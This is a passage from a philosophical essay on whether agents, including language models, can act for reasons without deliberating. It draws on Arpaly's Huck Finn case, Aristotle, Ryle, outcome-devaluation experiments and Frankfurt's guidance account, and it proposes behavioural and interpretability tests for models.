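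The phrase also doesn't give us a way to recognize the relation when it is present. A natural test is to change the attitudes and see whether the act changes to suit them. If the driver had believed she could avoid the child only by speeding up, we would expect her to have sped up. Passing such tests is good evidence that her attitudes cause the act because they fit it, but we would still need to explain what that consists in. Whether the phrase excludes every deviant causal chain is also open to dispute.

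### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly's best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) describes the episode that philosophers discuss most. Jim says he will consider himself free as soon as they sight the town of Cairo. Huck's conscience torments him because he believes that helping Jim is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim and meets two armed slave hunters, who ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out, and he says that the man is white. He returns to the raft convinced that he has done wrong.

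Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgment akrasia, and they usually have in mind someone who does worse than she thinks she should. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly uses "inverse akrasia" for cases in which the act is better than the one the agent thought best. In some of these cases, the agent does the better thing by luck. For example, Arpaly holds that if Huck had helped Jim through some primitive mechanism, like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes, he would not have acted for a reason.

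She attributes this kind of reading to Jonathan Bennett, who argued in 1974 that Huck's sympathy won out over his bad morality. This may be unfair to Bennett because, as Clarke notes, he used "sympathy" for every kind of fellow-feeling, and some fellow-feeling depends on seeing the other person as a person.

On Arpaly's own reading, Huck takes in evidence during his time on the raft that Jim is a person like himself, such as their shared language, knowledge and superstitions. Huck never deliberates about any of this, but he comes to treat Jim more and more as a friend, and one day finds himself apologizing to him. When the chance comes to turn Jim in, Huck is reluctant largely because he has come to perceive Jim as a person. Arpaly stresses that Huck doesn't have the belief that he is doing right at all, rather than having it but not thinking of it at that moment.

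If this is how Huck acts, the case counts against the demand for prior deliberation. It also suggests that a deliberation he might have gone through is a poor guide to the reason he acted on, because when he did deliberate, he decided to turn Jim in. The case also fits poorly with the usual definition of a motivating reason, which is roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reason that the agent takes to favour and justify her action. Huck does not think that anything about Jim justifies lying to the slave hunters. Arpaly and Schroeder can still say that Jim's being a person counts in favour of the lie from Huck's side, since it makes the lie sensible given what Huck cares about, even though he would deny this if asked.

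### Being rational and deserving praise

Arpaly claims that acts of inverse akrasia can be rational and that they can deserve moral praise. Huck's case illustrates both claims. An example from her *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), which Harman (2007) retells in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly’s Unprincipled Virtue for Philosophical Studies*, illustrates only the first. A woman quits her PhD programme in chemistry. Over time she has noticed many ways chemistry does not suit her, but she has never put them into words. As she leaves, she thinks she is probably making a mistake out of weakness of will. Later she realizes that she was acting on what she had noticed. Leaving was more rational than staying, though nobody would praise her morally for it.

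If she had foolishly decided to stay and then failed to do so out of laziness, she would have been lucky instead. Arpaly makes this distinction in the interview and gives an example of the opposite kind. A young admirer of Ayn Rand vows never to act on merely probable evidence, yet finds himself reluctant to sit on a chair that has collapsed before. He scolds himself for being irrational. But his reluctance is a sound response to the evidence, and if anything is irrational, it is the theory that makes him ashamed of it.

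According to Arpaly, people deserve moral praise for a right action if they do it for the reasons that make it right, and they deserve more praise the deeper the concern that moves them. She imagines an extremist, Ron, who wants to kill Tamara but refrains because he thinks it wrong to kill a fellow Jew, though not wrong to kill people in general. Ron acts for a reason he believes to be moral, but he deserves no praise because that reason isn't what makes it right to spare her.

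Arpaly also imagines Joseph Goebbels, who had fits of compassion that he usually suppressed, letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany at the end of a tiring day. Even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, he would deserve almost no credit, because his concern was so shallow that he acted on it only when tired. In her review of *Unprincipled Virtue*, Driver accepts that responding to the right reasons matters for praise, but she thinks the good a person can be expected to do is what ultimately matters, since someone may be tormented by the suffering he causes and still go on causing it.

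Acting for a reason therefore requires less than acting rationally or acting well. Ron and Goebbels both act for reasons. Several objections to Arpaly are about praise or rationality, so even if they are correct, they would not refute her claim about acting for reasons.

### Hidden principles and hidden judgments

In *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007), Robert Pippin sympathizes with Arpaly's attack on the standard theories of autonomy but thinks she misdescribes her cases. In his view, she mistakes an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles for an unknowing, unreflective response to what makes an action right. He also argues that she misreads her literary examples and often attacks views that nobody holds.

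On this suggestion, Huck has already half accepted that Jim deserves loyalty, and has only half accepted his town's morality. His apology to Jim looks like a step of this kind. But people normally appeal to their commitments when they argue with themselves, and Huck can find nothing to say on Jim's side. If a half-accepted principle can guide him without entering his thinking, it is hard to distinguish from the responsiveness Arpaly describes. The witty talker is a better example for Arpaly, since there is no obvious principle to which the talker might be half committed.

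Elinor Mason raises a different doubt, about whether Arpaly's cases are both rational and akratic. She would not call an act rational if its correctness is an accident from the agent's own point of view. Suppose someone has an inborn talent for telling the sex of chicks but cannot point to anything that supports his judgment. Mason says his first judgment does not seem rational, though later ones may be, once he is convinced that he is reliable. This suggests a dilemma about the chemistry student. If what she has noticed is not really available to her, it is just luck that she is right to leave. If it is available, perhaps she has quietly changed her mind about what is best, in which case she does not act against her judgment.

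The student is a clearer case of acting for reasons than the chick-sexer. Given what she wants from life, what she has noticed about her days in the laboratory makes sense of leaving, whereas a faint visual cue makes sense of "this one is male" only to somebody who knows what it indicates. She may also still sincerely believe that she ought to stay. But even if Mason is right that she has changed her mind, she did so without deliberating, because of things she had noticed. Arpaly and Schroeder need only that, so their argument does not require her to act against her own judgment (akrasia).

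### How much of the reason has to move someone

Harman's own objection is about how many of the features that make an act right have to motivate the person who does it. Olivia has a cookie she doesn't want and gives it to Annabelle because it will make Annabelle happy. Olivia seems to deserve praise. But Annabelle's happiness is only part of what makes the act right. It also matters that nobody gets hurt, that Olivia breaks no promise, and so on. Trudy gives Annabelle a cookie for the same reason, but she is obsessed with Annabelle and would hurt other people to please her, so she does not seem to deserve praise.

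Trudy deserves praise after all if acting on one central feature that makes an act right is enough, but if a person must act on every such feature, nobody ever deserves praise, because nobody takes in so much. Harman thinks Arpaly's best reply is that Olivia responds both to the fact that the cookie will make Annabelle happy and to the fact that there is no reason against giving it, while Trudy doesn't care about the second. This reply does not work for Huck, because there are reasons against his act, such as the law. His act is right partly because the harm of slavery outweighs those reasons, and he is hardly responding to all of that.

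This is a difficulty for a theory of praise, but we can still say that Trudy gives Annabelle the cookie for a reason. Likewise, the driver can brake because of the child without having registered that the road is dry and that no lorry is close behind her car, even though both facts help to make braking the right thing to do.

Followers of Aristotle may object that Huck is blameless but not praiseworthy, because a virtuous person does fine things for the sake of the fine, and Huck thinks he is giving in to weakness. Arpaly replies by comparing him with Aristotle's brave man, who does not have to force himself to defend his city because he fears disgrace more than death. Huck likewise needs no self-control to act on his concern for Jim. A simpler reply is that if Huck had meant to betray Jim and a coughing fit had kept him from speaking, he might be blameless for the silence, yet we would think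 of him quite differently. Arpaly grants that Huck would be a better person if his convictions were not appalling. People who mistake their virtues for vices tend to try to get rid of them, as Huck does in the canoe.

### The rest of the novel

Clarke thinks Arpaly's reading fails because of the last part of the book, which literary scholars call "the evasion". Jim is held in a cabin on a plantation and would be easy to free, but Huck's friend Tom Sawyer wants an escape like those in adventure novels, and Huck goes along with it. For three weeks they fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked. When Huck learns that Tom has known for some time that Jim is legally free, he does not condemn Tom.

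Clarke doubts that someone who saw Jim as fully a person would do this. He points out that Huck never questions slavery and shows no particular concern for the other enslaved people he meets. Near the end, when Jim gives up his chance of escape to stay with the wounded Tom, Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside". Clarke thinks Huck is explaining Jim's behaviour by treating him as an exception, which leaves Huck's racism intact. On this account, when Huck lied to the slave hunters, he had grasped only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than enslaved people usually got.

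Arpaly could reply that Huck loses sight of something he had perceived earlier, as people do under the influence of a domineering friend. Clarke allows that her account can be made consistent with the text, but thinks it is strained. He concludes from the novel that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome wrongful assumptions. After meeting the slave hunters, Huck gives up on such deliberation and resolves to do whatever comes "handiest at the time", which leads him into the evasion.

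This is a good argument for deliberating, but it does not show that people act for reasons only when they deliberate. Clarke's Huck also has a reason for lying, which is that Jim deserves better than what the slave hunters will do to him. He did not arrive at that reason by deliberating either. Clarke does not dispute that some inverse akratic acts deserve praise.

His more serious challenge is about evidence. The two accounts explain the lie to the slave hunters equally well, but Huck deserves praise on only one of them. We infer unconscious states from behaviour by asking what would best explain it, and here slightly different states would produce the same behaviour. The same problem arises for any person or system that cannot reliably tell us why it acted.

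### The dose case

On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the model can answer B for a reason even if it hasn't deliberated, endorsed anything or represented the poisoning *as* a reason. But some state inside it must represent, as a belief would, that 8,000 mg may poison the flatmate and that hospital would help. Another must function as a desire, perhaps that she come to no harm or that the user get sound advice. Together, these states must cause the model to answer B, and they must do so because they make recommending hospital sensible.

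The last condition requires more than a representation of poisoning that affects the answer. Training might have tied that representation directly to the word "hospital". The poisoning would then cause the right recommendation, much as conditioning makes Nagel's man go to the drinks machine, but the fact that the recommendation makes sense would play no part in causing it.

To tell the difference, the user could keep the poisoning fixed and change which response makes sense. For example, he could say that a flood has cut off the hospital and replace option A with a call to the poisons specialist who lives next door. The model should switch to A if its states work through their fit with the act, but keep answering B if it has only a fixed link from poisoning to hospital.

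Clarke's problem would remain even if a model passed many such tests, because different internal states can produce the same answers. The model might represent the danger to the flatmate's liver, or only that people give cautious answers to this sort of question. Researchers can alter a state in the middle of a forward pass and see whether the answer changes, which is impossible with Huck because we have only Twain's text.

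The regress argument also applies to models that write reasoning text. Each token of that text comes from a forward pass, and the model doesn't write further reasoning to choose the token. Suppose a model writes "overdose" and then, because of this, writes that the flatmate should go to hospital. If it does so for a reason, it must be able to respond to reasons without first writing out a deliberation. So anyone who thinks that models act for reasons when they write out their reasoning can't deny that the model gave the one-letter answer for a reason just because it wrote no reasoning first.

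Someone who thinks that models never have reasons can accept this argument without changing their mind. The regress supports a conclusion about people because everyone grants that people act for reasons, but nobody has to grant the same of a model. The condition about desire gives the sceptic the strongest grounds for doubt, especially as Arpaly and Schroeder identify intrinsic desires with states of the brain's reward system.

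## Habit and skill as rational action

The regress argument shows that people must be able to respond to reasons without deliberating, but it doesn't explain where that ability comes from. One old answer is that it comes from practice. On this view, a driver who has spent twenty years watching for hazards uses what she has learned when she brakes for a ball, even if she doesn't deliberate. Opponents accept that practice makes people fast and reliable, but they hold that the resulting behaviour is merely an effect of past repetition and isn't done for a reason.

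### Aristotle on character and choice

Aristotle holds in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people's repeated actions form their character. Athletes train for a contest by constantly practising the activity, and people become unjust or self-indulgent in the same way. In Book II, he compares virtues with crafts, since people become builders by building.

This raises a puzzle, because someone who does just acts would seem to be just already. Aristotle answers it in a chapter that one translation titles *The conditions of virtuous action as distinct from artistic production*. A man may write correctly by chance or because he is prompted, but he is a grammarian only if he does it from his own knowledge. To act as a just person does, someone must know what she is doing, but she must also choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm and lasting state of character. A shopkeeper who gives the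 right change only because an inspector is in the shop does a just act, but not as a just person would do it.

If virtuous acts must be chosen, it seems that no sudden act can be virtuous. For Aristotle, choice is a deliberate desire for something in our power. People start from an end, work out the means to it, and then desire those means. He says that acts done on the spur of the moment are voluntary but not chosen, and that children and animals also act voluntarily. On this account, the driver in the ball case brakes voluntarily but doesn't choose to brake.

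Aristotle thinks that sudden danger tests courage better than foreseen danger does. Someone who sees danger coming can calculate and prepare himself, while someone who stays calm in a sudden alarm has only his formed character to rely on. Translators disagree about whether he still chooses. One English version of the chapter, *Of courage improperly so called*, says that in sudden danger "we must choose according to our character". In another, *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, sudden actions only have to accord with character. The Greek sentence has a verb for choosing in its first half, about foreseen danger, but no verb in its second half, about sudden danger, so translators must decide whether to repeat the verb there.

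The conflict disappears if the brave man chose long before the alarm, when he settled which dangers are worth facing. It also disappears if an act counts as chosen when he could explain it by an end and a means, whether or not he worked them out beforehand. On Aristotle's account, the man's character produces the act, and the explanation he could give only describes what a man of his character aims at. This second solution therefore differs from the merely possible deliberation that Arpaly and Schroeder reject.

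Aristotle also describes how danger can reveal what someone's courage depends on. Professional soldiers and citizen soldiers may hold the same line equally well at first, and an observer might not be able to tell what either group is fighting for. When the danger grows too great, the professionals run, because they had faced it only in the belief that they were stronger, while the citizens stay and die because they think flight is disgraceful.

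Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, argues that an act has full moral worth only if it is both responsive to reasons and spontaneous, so an act that comes from deliberation always falls short in some way. He notes that people of exceptional goodness report responding spontaneously to demanding situations. His claim is stronger than Aristotle's view that a sudden act is better evidence of character, because it makes spontaneity part of the act's goodness. The reports give more support to Aristotle's claim. A rescuer who jumps into a river without thinking shows how much she cares, but someone who stops to check the current first may care just as much.

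### Ravaisson on how intention becomes inclination

In his 1838 doctoral thesis, *De l'habitude*, Félix Ravaisson tried to explain what happens to an intention as an act becomes habitual. He began by observing that repetition has opposite effects on what people undergo and what they do. Sensations fade when they continue or recur, while repeated movements become easier, quicker and surer. Someone who drinks spirits for pleasure gradually loses his sense of taste, but someone who studies flavours develops a more delicate one.

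Piazza (2025), in *Rethinking the Double Law of Habit with Maine de Biran*, traces this observation back to Joseph Butler, who applied it to morals in 1736. Butler thought that people who often see others in misfortune come to feel less pity, but become readier to help if they help often.

Ravaisson's own contribution is to argue that, as the effort fades, the movement becomes an inclination that no longer depends on will or reflection but remains intelligent. He claims that any tendency towards an end involves intelligence. The inclination forms gradually, and for as long as someone remains conscious of it, she finds that it tends towards the end she originally intended. When people reflect, they think of the end as something separate that they still have to reach. In habit, this distance shrinks until the idea of the end becomes part of the movement itself.

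Ravaisson thinks two rival explanations fail to account for this. A physical change in the organs might explain why a movement gets easier, but not why a person feels increasingly drawn to make it. It is also not enough to say that the mind comes to know the movement better, because people become less conscious of it as it improves. Ravaisson extends his account to morality in a passage in the Lyceum Institute's *Ravaisson on the Formation of Second Nature* (2023). He says that virtue begins as a tiring effort and becomes a pleasure through practice, and that education consists in establishing an inclination towards the good by getting people to act.

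The argument's weakest step is the claim that every tendency towards an end involves intelligence. A plant that grows towards the light seems to have such a tendency. Ravaisson would accept that the plant's growth involves intelligence, because he thinks that habit differs from instinct only in degree and that a single intelligence runs through all of life. But then the driver's digestion involves intelligence too, so the intelligence in her habit of braking is not enough to show that she brakes for a reason.

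One of Ravaisson's examples also suggests that a habit may stop serving a person's present ends. A man used to moving his hands and fingers forcefully writes less firmly than other people, because he involuntarily overshoots when a task needs less force. His hand still moves as it did for his old tasks, even though he now only wants to write a letter. Ravaisson also mentions voluntary movements that degenerate into tics.

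### Blind habit and intelligent skill

Maine de Biran, whose work Ravaisson drew on, worried much more about such failures. As Piazza explains, Biran thought that the ease with which we recognize a familiar object frees the mind for other things but also causes errors, because we can easily miss that the object has changed or been replaced. He compared a person who lives by habit to a sleepwalker.

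The best-known modern version of this contrast is in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle distinguished habits, which people acquire by drill, from skills, which they acquire by training. In a mere habit, each performance is a replica of the one before, whereas people exercising a skill modify each performance in the light of earlier ones and so are still learning. Adults walk along a pavement by habit, without minding their steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark also moves without reciting rules, but he is careful, tests his footholds and is ready for a slip. Ryle thought that the mountaineer's intelligence lies in how he climbs and does not require a separate act of thinking beforehand.

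Ryle's contrast gives skilled people what they need to act for reasons, but it seems to leave habit with nothing. Many philosophers have concluded that a habit explains an act only as a cause does. Suppose a man drives to his old office on the first day of a new job. If he explains that he did it out of habit, he tells us what went wrong, but he doesn't mention anything that counted in favour of going there. (Ryle himself would have objected to the word "cause", since he thought of habits as dispositions, and held that naming a disposition explains an act in a different way from naming its cause.)

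On Ryle's account, the driver in the ball case may be acting from habit or from skill. An instructor might have drilled her to brake whenever something round appears in the road, which would make her response a habit. But if she would brake more gently on ice, or steer instead of braking when a lorry is close behind, her response is a skill. The dose case is harder to classify. Chatting with a model does not retrain it, so giving one answer does not teach it to give a better one to the next user, and in that respect its performances are replicas. Within a single conversation, though, it can adjust its answer to almost anything the user writes, which Ryle would not expect of a drilled response.

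### Pollard and Railton

Bill Pollard argues that habits can involve reasons. In "Can Virtuous Actions Be Both Habitual and Rational?" (2003) and later papers, he describes habitual acts as repeated and automatic, but holds that the person is still responsible for them. She can usually stop herself, which distinguishes a habit from a reflex. For example, someone who makes tea every morning does it without deliberating, but her action still seems more rational than a sneeze.

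Pollard sees that the standard theories make it hard to explain why habitual acts are rational. If a rational act is one done for a reason, and a reason must figure in the person's thinking when she acts, then habitual acts are not rational. He proposes locating reasons even further outside the mind than philosophers usually do, so that a fact about the situation can be someone's reason even if she gives it no thought.

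This allows for habitual acts, but it leaves us to explain what connects the driver's reason to her braking. If her reason is simply the fact that a child may follow the ball, her braking might only happen to fit that fact. Davidson's question about the "because" therefore applies here too. Pollard can point to the habit as the connection, but a habit can form for one reason and later fit another by luck. Suppose a woman learned to lock her bicycle because her brother kept borrowing it. If he has since moved abroad and there are thieves about, she has an excellent reason to lock it, but that may not be why she still does.

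Peter Railton, who also raised the regress objection to Korsgaard, argues in "Practical Competence and Fluent Agency" (2009) that people who act fluently can be guided by reasons because their competence makes them sensitive to what matters in a situation. In "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014), he proposes a mechanism for this sensitivity. He describes emotion as part of a learning system that forms expectations about how good or bad outcomes would be and corrects them when things turn out differently. A nurse's sudden unease about a patient may therefore draw on her experience with hundreds of earlier patients, although she can't yet say what is wrong.

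On Railton's account, whether someone acts habitually for a reason depends on what she is sensitive to now. The bicycle owner locks her bicycle because of thieves if her readiness to lock it has come to depend on the risk of theft. Otherwise, she is only repeating what she used to do. Railton's nurse could still be wrong, especially if her earlier patients were unusual, but this would not show that she acted for no reason, since motivating reasons can be bad ones.

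The same distinction applies to language models. During post-training, developers may have rewarded a model for cautious medical advice because they wanted to protect people from poisoning. The developers' reason need not be the model's reason for answering B.

### Dreyfus and McDowell

Philosophers who agree that skilled action is intelligent still disagree about whether it involves concepts. Hubert Dreyfus, known for his criticism of early AI research, began a long exchange about this with his 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, "Overcoming the Myth of the Mental". He argued against John McDowell's view that human perception and action draw on conceptual capacities throughout.

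Dreyfus argued that beginners rely on concepts when they act, but experts do not. A learner follows rules such as "change gear at this speed", while an expert responds directly to what the situation calls for. A chess grandmaster can play very strong moves in seconds, which seems to leave no time for reasons. Dreyfus also described Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who lost the ability to make easy throws to first base but could still make difficult throws that left him no time to think. Dreyfus concluded that thinking about a skill can destroy it.

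In "What Myth?" (2007), McDowell replied that Dreyfus had misunderstood him. Conceptual capacities can be at work in an action even if the agent does not step back and consider it. A person catching a frisbee may move like a dog catching one, but she is also putting into practice her concept of catching a frisbee. She doesn't need a further concept for each arm movement. Knoblauch's trouble shows only that detached self-monitoring can interfere with a skill, and McDowell had never claimed that such monitoring accompanies all rational action.

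Dreyfus admitted that he had wrongly attributed to McDowell a conception of rationality as detached and governed by general rules, which McDowell had rejected in his work on Aristotle. McDowell accepted much of Dreyfus's description of absorbed action, including the claim that stepping back can spoil it. They continued to disagree about whether absorbed action involves concepts. Dreyfus held that people start using them when something interrupts their absorption.

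The driver's answer to her passenger, that a child might have run out, fits both accounts. McDowell can take it as a sign that the thought of a child was already part of her seeing the ball as a danger. Dreyfus can say that she first responded to the danger and applied the concept only when the passenger asked. Dreyfus thinks of coping as something a living body does, so on his view the model in the dose case isn't coping. McDowell's view doesn't exclude the model merely because it writes no reasoning, but it requires conceptual capacities of the kind rational animals have, and whether a model has those is controversial.

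### How much control experts keep

Some experiments seem to support Dreyfus. Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002) found that experienced golfers putted less accurately when they paid attention to their own swing than when they listened for a particular tone. Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) had found that expert golfers remember less about individual putts than novices do, as one would expect if experts putt largely without attention. But when the experts used an oddly shaped, weighted putter, they remembered more.

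Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain argue in "Cognition in Skilled Action" (2016) that such results don't show that experts act automatically. On their account, practice makes the details of a movement automatic, which frees attention for strategy, such as where to aim and what may go wrong. This cognitive control contributes more in harder conditions. A short putt on a flat practice surface requires little strategy, so listening for tones barely interferes with an expert's putting. The theory also fits the results with the odd putter, since an unfamiliar tool makes experts attend to details they normally ignore.

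Their case rests partly on reinterpreting other people's experiments and partly on experts' descriptions of what performing is like, which may be inaccurate. But it explains why skilled people so often report paying close attention, and how they cope with situations they have never met before. This control need not be deliberation. The driver braked within a fraction of a second of seeing the ball, but she may have already slowed down and moved her foot towards the brake when she entered a street with toys in the front gardens. Her attention to the street would then have helped to prepare the movement.

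### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists use a behavioural test called outcome devaluation to tell whether an animal acts to get a certain result or only out of habit. The experimenter trains the animal to do something for a reward, makes the reward worthless to it, and then checks whether the animal still does the same thing.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then made some rats averse to the earned food by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats were made averse to the free food instead. In the final test, pressing the lever produced no food. Rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

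The test had to be run without food because, if pressing had still produced pellets, the rats might have stopped simply because each press now brought them something nasty. Without pellets, they could adjust only by combining two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. The comparison with the free food shows that the rats were not pressing less just because they had been ill.

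Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. After devaluation, rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing about as much as before. Psychologists took this to mean that the first group pressed to get the food, whereas extended training had given the second group a habit that the sight of the lever could trigger. On this reading, the first group had something close to Davidson's primary reason, with something like a belief about what pressing does and something like a desire for the result.

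Researchers have had difficulty producing the same change in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had volunteers press buttons for snacks, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day cut back on pressing for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) later reported five experiments in which extensive training failed to produce stronger habits. In two of them, people acted to avoid something unpleasant. In another, they had to stop responding for outcomes that no longer earned anything. The other two were attempts to repeat the 2009 study.

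People do have habits despite these failures, as the example of the man who drives to his old office shows. But volunteers in a laboratory pay attention and may guess what the experimenter is looking for. How long they have to respond also matters. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) gave people several days of practice at pressing particular keys for particular symbols, and then switched some of the keys. With enough time, people pressed the new keys correctly. When they had to respond very fast, they often pressed the old ones. They had formed a habit, but they usually overrode it when they had time.

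A similar test would put the driver on a closed film set, where the crew has told her that they will roll balls across the road and that no children are present. If she no longer brakes for balls, her braking on ordinary streets probably depends on the danger to children. If she still brakes the first few times, Hardwick's results suggest that habit contributes to her fastest responses. That would not settle whether she brakes for a reason on an ordinary street, where both habit and the danger to children might make her brake.

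### Devaluing an outcome for a language model

Researchers could run a version of this devaluation test on a language model by changing what the user wants and checking whether a trained response changes in the same forward pass. The earlier flood test changed what going to hospital would achieve, whereas this one changes which result is worth having and keeps each option's results the same.

To copy Adams's experiments closely, a team could train a model on an invented warehouse in which the left chute delivers apples and the right chute delivers pears. The customer always wants apples, so training rewards the answer "left". Some copies of the model would get a hundred examples and others many thousands. In the test prompt, the team would tell each copy that the customer has become allergic to apples and ask for a one-word answer, without repeating what each chute delivers. A copy that answers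 "right" has combined the new information with what it learned about the chutes. In a control prompt, the customer would be allergic to walnuts, which neither chute delivers, and the answer should stay "left".

In the dose case, the user could say that he is writing a first-aid quiz and needs the incorrect option. There is no longer a flatmate to keep safe. The model should now answer A for 8,000 mg and B for 1,000 mg, the reverse of its usual answers. If it only linked large doses to the word "hospital", it would still answer B for 8,000 mg.

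Researchers should look at the model's score for each letter as well as the letter it answers with. Suppose B normally leads A by 6 points, which gives it a probability of about 99.8%. If the quiz prompt cuts the lead to 5 points, B still has a probability of about 99.3%, so the user would hardly ever see a different letter. The new purpose has had some effect, but far too little to outweigh the trained response.

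No published study appears to have tested outcome devaluation in a language model in this way. The nearest work may be *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested a language model agent in grid environments. The researchers changed the grid's layout without making the task harder, and added tasks with more than one goal. They also used probes, which try to read particular information from a model's internal activations, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. The agent coped well with the changed layouts and with goals that were only a means to something else. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals also affected its behaviour, as one might expect from a habit. The study did not, however, train the agent to respond in order to get an outcome and then make that outcome worthless.

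"Reasoning or Reciting?" (2023), an older study by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, changed the rules of familiar tasks instead of their goals. For example, it asked models to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. The models, which included GPT-4, did consistently worse than on the usual versions, though often better than chance. Current models are much more capable, so the results tell us little about how they would do. But they do suggest that a model can understand an instruction and still be pulled towards the answer that training made familiar, as Hardwick's volunteers were towards the old keys.

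Current models would probably pass easy versions of the devaluation test, since they often change their answers when users explain what they want. A more informative test would use responses that training has heavily reinforced, such as cautious medical advice. Even then, a model might fail for a reason other than habit. It might keep answering B because it doubts that the quiz is real and thinks someone may be in danger. To check for this, researchers could ask it separately what the user wants, or use a task in which nobody could get hurt.

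A pass would also mean something different for a model than for a rat, because Adams and Dickinson changed what the rats themselves wanted, while the quiz prompt changes what the user wants. When a customer changes her order from coffee to tea and the waiter brings tea, he responds to her wishes, but we assume he does so because he wants to serve her, or at least to keep his job. If the model switches to A, its answer depends on the user's purpose and on what each option would achieve, but the model might not want anything itself.

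## Frankfurt's guidance account and word-by-word generation

The accounts so far explain an act by what lies behind it, such as a belief and a desire, an endorsement or years of practice. In *The problem of action* (1997, first published in 1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is happening, not on what lies behind it. This makes the dose case harder, because a single letter hardly has time to go off course.

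### Control during the movement

*Lecture 12*, from the course *Mind and Reality*, quotes Frankfurt's statement of the problem, which is to explain the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him". Frankfurt objected that Davidson's causal account explains this difference entirely by earlier events. On that account, two movements could be exactly alike while they last, yet only one would be an action, because of events that were over before it began. He thought that people stand in a special relation to their movements while they are acting, which a theory about earlier causes leaves out.

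Frankfurt described a man at a party who means to spill his drink as a signal for his accomplices to begin a robbery. The thought makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and the drink spills. His belief and desire cause the movement they favour, but he has no control over his shaking hand, so the spill is not an action. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories from such cases and start from the intuition that control identifies agency.

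Frankfurt's own account begins with purposive movement. As Carter reports, he called behaviour purposive when adjustments to its course can make up for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. The pupils of the eye behave purposively in this sense, because a mechanism widens them to suit the remaining light when the light fades. But a movement is an action only when the agent guides it, so a person does not act when her pupils widen, since the guidance comes from a mechanism in her eye and nervous system.

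Frankfurt applied the same contrast to a spider. Its legs would move in a similar pattern whether it walked or a boy pulled strings tied to them, but the spider makes the movements only when it walks. Frankfurt concluded that action cannot depend on abilities that only people have. *Lecture 12* mentions the possible reply that spiders may have intentions, in which case a causal theory could also count the spider's walking as action.

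An agent can guide a movement without ever correcting it. Frankfurt describes a driver coasting downhill under gravity alone, whom Carter names Al. Al is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he may never touch the brake or turn the wheel. The car still moves under his guidance, because he is ready to intervene and could do so effectively.

An action in Frankfurt's sense need not be done for a reason. While the driver in the ball case waits at a red light, she might drum her fingers on the wheel. She controls the rhythm and would recover it if a finger slipped, but she may have no reason for drumming. She also guides her braking, since she would press harder if the car slid on wet leaves. She would do the same if she were only testing the brakes, so her guidance establishes that the braking is an action, which some reason could explain, but not that she brakes because of a child.

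### Whose guidance?

If readiness to intervene is enough for guidance, too many things seem to count as a person's actions. A passenger in Al's car might be watching the road and able to pull the handbrake, but leaving it alone doesn't make the coasting her action. Frankfurt can reply that she would step in only to prevent a crash, whereas Al is keeping the car on a course he has settled on. Causal theorists have a simple explanation for this difference: Al intends to coast down the hill, and his intention keeps him from braking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers now think intentions guide actions as well as start them. On their view, a causal theory should include the guidance Frankfurt describes, so his account isn't a rival to it.

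In 1969, Frankfurt described a man who does something on his own while a second man stands ready to make him do it if he shows signs of deciding otherwise. Frankfurt held that the first man is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. In *Frankfurt vs Frankfurt*, Di Nucci argues that this example fails if guidance is what makes something an action. If an engineer with a remote control would override Al whenever he tried to stop, Al could no longer intervene effectively. He would then seem to have lost his guidance of the car, although he coasts exactly as before.

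Frankfurt could answer that Al can still steer around a pothole. The engineer would stop him from abandoning his course but not from correcting departures from it, and guidance requires only the ability to make those corrections. If the engineer would block them too, Al does not seem to be guiding the vehicle.

It is harder to say when the agent herself is guiding a movement, and not just one of her parts. The mechanisms that widen a person's pupils and those that steady her arm as she reaches for a glass are all parts of her, and Frankfurt did not explain in detail what makes the steadying her own. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* uses psychological research to develop a notion of guidance by the individual. One possible test is whether corrections to the movement can draw on whatever else she perceives and wants. Her arm stops if she notices that the glass is someone else's, but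 her pupils widen in the dark whatever she wants. This test would make guidance by the agent a matter of degree, and it would apply to language models as well as people.

### Writing towards a rhyme

To guide a line of text, a language model needs an aim as well as chances to correct the line as it writes. It has many such chances, because a line takes many forward passes. Some of the clearest evidence that it also has an aim comes from rhyming couplets, where the word at the end of a line limits what can sensibly come before it.

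In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether it had improvised until the end of the line and only then found a rhyme, the team used an auxiliary network that breaks the model's activity down into features, each of which responds to a recognizable word or topic. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit".

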